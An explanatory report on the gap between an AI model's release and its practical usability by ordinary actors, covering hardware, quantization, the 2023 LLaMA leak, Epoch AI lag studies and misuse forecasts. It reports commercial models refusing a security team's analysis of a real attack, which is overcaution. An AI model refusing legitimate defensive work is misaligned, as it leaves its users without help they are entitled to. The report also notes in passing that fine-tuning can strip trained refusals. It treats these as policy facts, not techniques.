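# Measuring when a released AI capability becomes usable by ordinary actors

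## Why a release date is not the date a capability becomes usable

The usability date of an AI capability is the first date on which a stated kind of actor can do a stated task with it, at a stated success rate and within a stated budget and time. It often falls well after the release date, which is the day a developer publishes the model. The release date is easy to record, but a person who wants to use the published files still needs a machine that can run them, working software, sometimes a modified version of the model, and enough skill to get useful results. Getting these may take a week or several years, and some people never do.

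The difference between release and usability matters most in forecasts of misuse. A forecaster who counts from the release date assumes that everyone gains the capability that day, but a well-funded laboratory may gain it at once and a hobbyist much later.

### Weights, machines and hosts

Current AI models consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways a developer can share a trained model by how much access outsiders get. At the most restricted level, they get none. At the next levels, they can use the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests), and some developers also let customers retrain it through the API. Open-weight models give the most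 access, because anyone may download the weights and run them.

Open weights are not the same as open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for the usability date, since the weights are enough to run and modify the model. It matters more that a release cannot be undone, because copies spread and no one can recall them. A model that is too big for home users on release day will therefore still be available when hardware or software catches up with it.

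Running a model, known technically as inference, requires holding its weights in fast memory. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* how many graphics cards this takes. Using the H100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory that cost about $25,000 at the time, the model needs at least eight cards at 8 bits and eleven at 16. Processing the longest text the model accepts requires a twelfth, because the data it stores about that text takes up another 123 gigabytes. The cards alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000. A small model of 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. Storing each parameter in even fewer bits,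 which engineers call quantization, lets people run more models on the hardware they have, with some loss of quality.

Someone without such hardware can rent it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where an open model can run: the user's own machines, general cloud computers, and the servers of companies that specialise in hosting models. Users of a specialised host pay by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the cards for DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000, while DeepSeek charged 27 cents per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written for its own hosted version.

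Hosted access also lets the host log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or swap the model for another without notice, whereas nobody watches a model on a private machine. These controls can hamper legitimate users too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the company's response team had access to commercial models but could not use them to analyse the attack, because they refused requests containing real attack commands. The team instead analysed the more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model running on its own servers.

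Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It can teach a model a minority language or how to draft contracts, and it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Full fine-tuning takes far more memory than inference. Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 terabytes, four times what it needs to run at 16 bits. Lighter methods train only a small set of added numbers and need much less memory. One person can also fine-tune a model for many others, who can download the modified copy.

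### Five conditions

Each element of the definition is necessary. To judge whether a model that runs on a laptop is usable, a reader needs to know which laptop, how fast the model runs, what it is used for and how often its answers are right. The same model may subtitle home videos well enough for a family but never translate contracts well enough for a lawyer.

The closest published concept to the usability date is in Commey's paper, a mathematical model of who gains when a developer withholds a model. Commey defines an actor's access time as the first moment that actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability, and treats the lag between the release of weights and their effective use as a separate quantity. The capability has to be specified because a model that can find a software flaw may be of little help in carrying out a whole intrusion. Commey also wants release records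 to track four milestones: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and deployment by each kind of actor. Even the first three can be far apart. OpenAI released the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing the model.

Five conditions must hold before an ordinary actor can use a released capability. The table lists them with waiting times from an invented case. A volunteer at a village archive wants to transcribe handwritten parish registers for under $2,000, at one register per weekend, with nine entries in ten correct. A developer publishes suitable weights on 1 March.

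| Condition | What ends the wait | Wait in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can download the weights, or a host offers the model | 0 weeks |
| Hardware | The actor can afford a machine with enough memory | 10 weeks |
| Software | A program runs this model on that machine | 3 weeks |
| Adaptation | Someone compresses or fine-tunes the model for the task, if it needs that | 8 weeks |
| Know-how | The actor can operate the model, judge its output and act on it | 4 weeks |

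Suppose first that all the waits run side by side. The volunteer saves up for a graphics card while strangers on the internet write the software and fine-tune a version on old handwriting, and practises meanwhile on a friend's computer. The usability date is then the latest of the five:

max(0, 10, 3, 8, 4) = 10 weeks, or 10 May.

Now suppose the volunteer has no help and must do things in order: save for the card, get the software to run on it, fine-tune the model in the evenings, and only then learn to check the results. The delays add:

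0 + 10 + 3 + 8 + 4 = 25 weeks, or 23 August.

In most real cases, some steps have to happen in sequence and others can overlap, so the longest chain of dependent steps determines the date. If fine-tuning has to wait for the software, and practice has to wait for the fine-tuned version, those three steps take 15 weeks. The ten weeks of saving overlap with them, so the capability becomes usable on 14 June.

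The distinction shows which improvements would make the capability usable sooner. If the volunteer got a free graphics card on 1 March, they would save the full ten weeks when working alone, but only two with strangers helping, because the handwriting version would still take eight. In the in-between case, they would save nothing. We can therefore infer little about usability from a fall in hardware prices until we know whether hardware was delaying the actor.

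There may also be more than one route. If a host offers the fine-tuned model, the volunteer needs no card, and because the other waits run in parallel, the usability date moves up from 10 May to 26 April, eight weeks after release. Commey takes the earliest of several independent routes. The usability date is likewise the earliest date across all routes, with each route's date set by its own longest chain of waits. If the archive forbids sending its scans to an outside company, the hosted route is unavailable and the date remains 10 May.

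When the waits are uncertain, the last of the five tends to end later than any single estimate suggests. Suppose five independent waits each average six months and follow the exponential distribution, the usual model for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. The last one ends after an average of 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) months, or about 13.7. A forecaster who takes the maximum of the five averages would predict six. Assuming independence probably overstates the gap, since a popular model attracts programmers, fine-tuners and writers of tutorials at the same time.

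### Two earlier ways of thinking about access

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, which they divide into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to host, run and adapt a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, software libraries, the ability to fine-tune, licences, age limits and the skill needed to operate the model. Utility is how useful the model is to a given population once they have access, including which languages it handles, whether it takes images and how much text it can read at once. They compared the accessibility of two open-weight and two closed models and found that similar considerations applied to all four.

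Most of this framework carries over. Resourcing corresponds to the hardware condition and part of adaptation. Technical usability corresponds to software, the rest of adaptation and some of know-how. Utility belongs in the definition itself, under task and success rate. The framework is an inventory without dates or thresholds, though, so it can show that a model is hard to access but not when that will change. Its "technical skill" also covers only skill with AI models. Someone who runs a model perfectly may still be unable to do what its answers describe if the task needs tacit know-how, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down.

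*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time, because a dollar buys more computation and the same computation produces better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The trends cited in the paper roughly account for this drop. Graphics cards doubled in computation per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation required about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years.

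The paper distinguishes two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year. In its example, a big investor reaches "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last, by which time the big investor is far beyond it.

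Publishing weights removes the training barrier at once, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, so their curves do not give a usability date for an open model. The distinction still applies to the cost of running a model. A usability date tracks the access effect, which is the change in who can afford to do a fixed task. Benchmark lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier test score, compares two developers who are both advancing and does not account for the user. The two are easy to confuse. Models that run on home computers still trail the best models by a wide margin, but that is no reassurance if the task needs only the capability of last year's best model.

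### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to block access to a fixed AI capability forever would become steadily more invasive and less effective. A capability such as helping a novice attack a power grid gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Policies aimed at the frontier, the most capable models of the day, can instead concentrate on a few huge computing clusters.

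Toner's alternative is what she calls an adaptation buffer, the limited time between when people learn what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when those actors can do it. Governments and companies can use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help utilities repair their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better testing can lengthen it by revealing a coming capability earlier. Toner cautions that the buffer may still prove too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much more dangerous.

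Current estimates of the buffer mostly stop at a release date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability as time for defenders to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A criminal group with its own servers and programmers may have no more delay than that. For an actor who needs a further 25 weeks, like the lone archive volunteer, the buffer is about a year. The buffer may therefore be shortest for the most capable actors.

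Defenders have usability dates too, since a software patch protects nobody until someone has tested and installed it. Commey models the race between defenders and adversaries with a formula that treats both sides' waiting times as random. If defenders with early access take two years on average to deploy protection, and adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute for the withheld model, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first. An unlimited head start would give them about the same chance. These inputs are illustrative, and Commey says that nobody has measured the real ones. The result is still a reason not to judge a head start by its length on the calendar.

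### What the model adds

A capability can become usable yet change very little if people could already do the same thing by other means. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the actor, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what open models add, judges how easily defences could adjust, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

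In their own two trial runs, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had long used such tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already done clear harm. The software assessment dates from early 2024 and needs redoing because, according to AISI, two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

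Developers have begun to compare new models with what is already available. Before releasing open weights in 2025, OpenAI gave extra weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes comparisons with rival models that people could already get. Most evaluations still do not measure systematically against such baselines, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

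The choice of baseline can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the problem that if reviewers compare each new release only with the previous one, every step may look harmless while the total keeps growing. A model may also add nothing on release day for an actor who cannot run it, but add a great deal two years later, once a fine-tuned version fits on a home computer. By then, other tools may have caught up and shrunk the difference. Reviewers therefore have to compare the model with whatever else that actor could use on the actor's usability date. Since nobody knows that date in advance, Commey proposes that reviewers reopen a release decision when circumstances change, such as when the cost of running models drops sharply or someone removes a model's safeguards.

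## LLaMA, 2023: from leaked weights to a laptop in about a week

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Someone leaked the weights about a week later, and about a week after that a programmer released software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. Many of the people involved posted what they did and when, so the case gives real dates for the kind of waits in the archive example.

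The standard comparison at the time was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020. Anyone could pay to use it over the internet, but OpenAI kept the weights, and running them would have taken several data-centre cards. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on more text than usual, so that they would perform well and still be cheap to run. The four models, usually called 7B, 13B, 30B and 65B, have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 13B model scored 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9%, and it fitted on one data-centre card. The 7B model scored only 35.1%, so the label "GPT-3 class", which people soon gave to the whole family, overstated the ability of the version that most early experiments used.

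### From the leak to a laptop

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a noncommercial licence meant to prevent misuse. A user of the forum 4chan then posted a torrent that let anyone download them. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to a Thursday evening in India, which would be 2 March, while The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) gives 3 March. The access condition now held for anyone willing to ignore the licence, but most people still lacked a machine and a program that could run the files.

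On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor. Gerganov wrote in the first *README.md* that the program "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly. That version ran only the 7B model, and only on Macs with Apple's own chips, and its text usually got much worse after 30 to 40 tokens. In the sample run it wrote about 18 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

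The programmer Simon Willison had the 7B model running on a 64 GB MacBook Pro that night and the 13B model the next morning. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had expected this to take a few more years.

Smaller devices followed within days. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023), lists a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory running the 7B model on 11 March at about ten seconds per token. A Pixel 6 phone produced one token every 26 seconds on 13 March, and an older Pixel 5 produced one per second the next day. At the Raspberry Pi's speed, a 75-word paragraph takes about 17 minutes. Gerganov's log shows the program setting aside about 4.5 GB for this model, more than the Pi's memory, so the board probably had to keep fetching parts of the model from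 much slower storage. These demonstrations showed that the model could run on such devices, but few people would have wanted to work that way.

The laptop version was much closer to useful, but it still took some skill to run. Willison's notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, begin with a 240 GB download. The user then had to compile the program, install a slightly older version of Python because a required library did not yet support the newest one, convert the weights to another format and compress them. One commenter under Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* wanted to try it but lacked the time and "mental bandwidth" for the download and the build.

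LLaMA became usable for a programmer with a recent Mac on 10 March, a week after the leak and two weeks after the announcement. For someone with only general computer skills, the date was probably nearer the end of the month. In a 29 March entry in *80 posts tagged “llama”*, Willison called GPT4All, a fine-tuned LLaMA with ready-built programs for Mac, Windows and Linux, the easiest way to get such a chatbot running at home.

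### How quantization shrinks a model

Nobody's laptop changed in that week. What changed was the amount of memory the model needed, and most of the saving came from quantization. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains the basic 4-bit format in llama.cpp. The program cuts the long list of weights into blocks of 32 and chooses one number, the scale, for each block. It divides every weight in the block by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number between −8 and 7, and stores that whole number. There are sixteen possibilities, so each one fits in four bits. When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored number by the scale to get back roughly the original weight:

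stored number = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = scale × stored number

One simple rule sets the scale to the largest weight, ignoring signs, divided by 7. In this example of six invented weights, the scale is 0.63 ÷ 7 = 0.09.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.09 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.67 | 5 | 0.45 | +0.03 |
| −0.11 | −1.22 | −1 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
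| −0.63 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 3 | 0.27 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.56 | 2 | 0.18 | +0.04 |

Rounding can move a weight by at most half the scale, or 0.045. Kurt gives the standard approximation for the typical (root-mean-square) error, which is the scale divided by the square root of 12. That predicts 0.026 here, and the error in the table is 0.025. Each extra bit roughly halves the scale, and therefore the typical error. The model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs at every step, and the errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative.

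Small blocks limit the damage from an unusually large weight. If the six weights get a seventh neighbour of 2.8, the scale rises to 0.4, and three of the original six (−0.11, 0.02 and 0.14) now round to zero. In a block of 32, one such weight can reduce the precision of only 31 others. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) tested a single scale for each whole table of weights, and at 4 bits every method in that study failed badly.

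The scales also take up space. A block of 32 weights at 4 bits each uses 128 bits, and a 16-bit scale brings it to 144, or 4.5 bits per weight. The first llama.cpp files came to about 5 bits per weight. The next table compares the sizes from simple multiplication with the 4-bit sizes published in llama.cpp's *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits (2 bytes each) | At exactly 4 bits (half a byte each) | Published 4-bit size |
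|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB | 3.9 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB | 38.5 GB |

The published sizes are in gigabytes of 1.07 billion bytes rather than 1 billion, and a running model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. After compression, almost any laptop could still run 7B, and a good one could run 13B. Gerganov noted in the first release that a MacBook with 64 GB could in theory run even 65B.

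Compression also made the model faster, because the processor had less data to fetch for each token. On an M1 Pro MacBook with 32 GB of memory, the 7B model took 127 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 55 at 4 bits.

### What the rounding costs in quality

In March 2023 nobody knew how much worse the compressed models were. Gerganov said so in the release notes, and three days later Willison still had not seen a robust comparison.

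By August the llama.cpp developers had measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). Compressing LLaMA from 16 bits to 4 raised perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7B model and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13B model. The 4-bit 13B model predicted text better than the 16-bit 7B model, in about half the memory, so someone short of memory is usually better off compressing a larger model. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed this more generally, finding that for a fixed amount of memory, going from 16 bits to 4 and using the freed memory for more parameters improved accuracy on every dataset. At 3 and 2 bits the pattern reversed.

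Tests on real tasks also show small losses at 4 bits. Kurt compressed Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 descendant of LLaMA 7B, in thirteen ways and ran each version on five tests covering mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The average score was 69.5 at 16 bits and between 68.0 and 69.2 in the four 4-bit formats. The lowest 4-bit score came from the oldest and simplest format, the one in the worked example. The coarsest 3-bit version averaged 65.5 and lost more than nine points on mathematics word problems.

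*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) looked at longer tasks, in which models call software tools to process data. It compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three sizes of Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight family, and found no detectable difference between the two versions, although the margins of error were wide.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found larger losses when it tested models on questions about patient records. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 70B's memory use dropped from 148 GB to 54 GB, but its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%. A hobbyist may not mind, but a hospital might not accept about two-thirds more errors. At 8 bits, which should be safer, the same model scored only 65.1%, and another 70-billion-parameter model fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found nearly the opposite, with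 8-bit methods reliable and 4-bit losses varying by method and task. The most likely explanation is that the method and the software matter as much as the number of bits. Users therefore cannot assume that a compressed model performs like the original without testing it on the task at hand.

### Alpaca: from completing text to following instructions

LLaMA as Meta trained it could only continue text. The 7B model on Willison's laptop completed "The first man on the moon was" with a correct paragraph about Neil Armstrong, and it wrote a working Python function from the function's first line. Willison could not find a prompt that made it summarise an article. Its suggested names for a coffee shop run by otters included "The Stag and Doe Café", which has nothing to do with otters. Chatbot developers address this with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on examples of requests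 and good responses.

On 13 March, a Stanford group released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a cheap method for training LLaMA to follow instructions. The group started with 175 pairs of requests and answers written by people, and used them to prompt text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on the generated pairs took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs and cost less than $100.

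Alpaca's low price depended on Meta having already paid to train LLaMA 7B. Training Alpaca took 24 card-hours, whereas Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 for LLaMA 7B, over 3,000 times as many.

Five of the Stanford authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With a sample this small, its true win rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 43% to 58%. The test used single, everyday requests, such as emails and social media posts. Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. It gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and it wrote fluent misinformation on request. Willison pointed out that the comparison had probably used the 16-bit model, so the result did not show that the 4 GB laptop version was equally good.

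The group published the data and training recipe immediately but withheld the weights while it sought Meta's permission. By 16 March the hosting company Replicate had trained its own copy and published instructions for doing the same on rented GPUs. On 21 March Willison quoted Andy Matuschak, who was confused by some physics on a flight and got an explanation from a 13B Alpaca running on a laptop. That is better evidence of usability than a phone that needs 26 seconds per token, though it is one experienced user's success on one question.

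### The longer wait for a GPT-4-class model

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca appeared. Willison first ran a model of that class at home almost 21 months later, on 7 December 2024, using the same MacBook Pro as in 2023 (Willison 2024, *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*). The model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 42 GB. His first attempt used up all the memory and crashed the machine, but the second worked after he closed the web browser and code editor. With different software, the laptop generated about 8.7 tokens a second.

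The label "GPT-4 class" is approximate. On LiveBench, which tests many kinds of task, Llama 3.3 70B and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo both scored 49.8. But the Llama score is for the uncompressed model, and Willison suspected that one unusually strong category had raised Llama's average.

Most of this wait was for a model about the size of LLaMA 65B with GPT-4's abilities, which nobody had yet published. Hardware and software explain less of it, because llama.cpp supported LLaMA 65B by mid-2023, and that model fits in 64 GB at 4 bits. Llama 3.3 70B is only slightly larger. Meta had released a GPT-4-class model, Llama 3.1 405B, earlier in 2024, but even at 4 bits its weights fill about 203 GB, more than three times the laptop's memory.

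The week it took to get LLaMA's leaked weights running on a laptop in March 2023 measures only how quickly people could run a suitable model once they had it. GPT-3's abilities took nearly three years to reach a laptop, and for most of that time nobody had released a small enough model with those abilities.

Since then, people have kept getting better small models that run on machines they already own. By July 2025, Willison (2025) had run versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 Air on a laptop. In June 2026, Gerganov, quoted in Willison's *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, reported using Qwen 3.6 27B almost daily for small coding jobs. The model's 4-bit file is 16.8 GB, less than half the size of LLaMA 65B's, but Gerganov runs it on a high-end desktop Mac or a top consumer graphics card.

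### The misuse people expected

The leak quickly brought predictions of harm. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in The Verge, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Willison listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation as possible harms, and noted that people running a model at home were not subject to the limited controls that companies like OpenAI could apply.

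On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to warn of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations and to ask what risk assessment Meta had done (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023). They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it.

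Three months after the leak, the letter cited only two incidents involving LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public Alpaca demo. The senators attributed the withdrawal to false and troubling answers, while Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and weak content filters. The serious abuse described in the letter involved other models. People had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make fake pornography of real people, and ChatGPT, a closed service, for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

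Later evidence supports the clear harm that Kapoor and colleagues found in the image example more strongly than it supports the predictions about text. The forecasts of spam and fraud from LLaMA are hard to confirm or refute, because a model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider, and readers can seldom tell which model wrote a scam email. The Stanford group added a hidden statistical watermark to the demo's output but acknowledged that anyone who trained their own copy could avoid it.

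The senators' example also shows why a forecast has to name the task. A small model on a laptop could write a short begging letter by late March 2023, but a romance scam requires weeks of consistent conversation. In its original setup, llama.cpp could use only 512 tokens of context, or roughly 380 words, so by itself it would soon have had no access to what the scammer had already told the victim.

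## Epoch AI's graphics-card study, 2025: how far home computers trail the frontier

People got LLaMA running at home about a week after it leaked, but they waited almost 21 months for a home-sized model with roughly GPT-4's abilities. In 2025 Epoch AI measured how long the wait for a comparable home-sized model usually lasts. It compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. The home models matched scores the frontier had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The card sold for under $2,500 without the rest of the computer.

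### What fits on one card

Epoch first had to settle which models a card can run. A model at work fills the card's memory with three things:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

The KV (key-value) cache is the model's working memory. The model stores a set of numbers for each token it has read or written, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text before writing the next token. The cache therefore grows with the text. The overhead is a fixed amount of memory for the software that drives the card.

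Epoch assumed that weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical at 4 bits, the cache takes 6.6 GiB for a text of 8,000 tokens, and overhead takes 2 GiB. A GiB is 1.07 billion bytes, so Epoch counted 22.4 GiB of memory for the RTX 4090, sold as a 24 GB card, and 29.8 GiB for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

On the RTX 5090, the cache and overhead leave 29.8 − 6.6 − 2.0 = 21.2 GiB for weights, or 22.8 billion bytes. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 42 billion parameters, which Epoch rounds down to 40 billion. The same calculation gives 27 billion for the RTX 4090.

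Eight thousand tokens is not much for a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes the cache to about 15 GiB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits on the RTX 5090 then drops to about 25 billion parameters.

| Card and length of text | Card memory (GiB) | Cache and overhead (GiB) | Left for weights (GiB) | Largest model |
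|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 8,000 tokens | 22.4 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 27 billion |
| RTX 5090, 8,000 tokens | 29.8 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 42 billion |
| RTX 4090, 20,000 tokens | 22.4 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 11 billion |
| RTX 5090, 20,000 tokens | 29.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 25 billion |

Other choices in the study instead lengthen the measured lag. Epoch counted only models whose weights fit entirely on the card. Users can run somewhat larger ones by moving part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower, or by compressing it below 4 bits, which reduces quality. The rule also disadvantages mixture-of-experts models, which hold many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Epoch expects that allowing the use of ordinary memory and heavier compression would shorten the lag modestly.

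### Four tests and four lags

For each test, Epoch drew one straight line through the best scores over time for home-sized models and another for frontier models, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
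| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Ratings from users who vote on models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025, a little over seven months later.

EXAONE is a reasoning model, though, so the longer cache matters. Its weights take about 16 GiB at 4 bits, so with 15 GiB of cache and 2 GiB of overhead it would need 33 GiB, more than the RTX 5090 has. The best GPQA score in Epoch's data from a model under 25 billion parameters is 68.9%, from Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus in April 2025. The lag would therefore have been somewhat longer if Epoch had allowed room for long answers.

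Three of the lags are close together partly because the Artificial Analysis index of the time included the other two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The LMArena lag is the most independent of the four and also the longest. A small model can catch up on an exam while people still prefer the older, larger one. For example, Phi 3 Medium, another small Microsoft model, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, yet LMArena's voters rated it 74 points lower. A gap that size on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 40% of votes against GPT-4. The gap on LMArena was closing, however, because home-sized models gained about 125 points a year and frontier models about 80.

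Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than measured. The study also took its scores from leaderboards and developers rather than testing compressed models on a gaming card. Judging by compression tests on LLaMA's successors, the 4-bit versions would usually score a point or two lower, and occasionally much lower.

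### The lag without the size limit

A home user's lag comes partly from the card and partly from the general gap between open and closed models. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open models of any size had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023, with a plausible range of roughly one to five. If so, having to fit on one gaming card added something like three to nine months. This figure is rough because it subtracts one study's lag from another's, and the two used different tests and periods. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag for open models of any size was 5 to 22 months.

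Epoch AI estimated that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

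Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how much this rule matters. It scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the looser rule it can count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

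*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using another index from Artificial Analysis. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. On 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so it is smallest on launch day. Epoch's daily average also covers the weeks between releases. Raschka's launch-day figures for earlier models range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

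*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models become able to finish tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation arrived at about twice that. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, performed like OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two:

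chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time.

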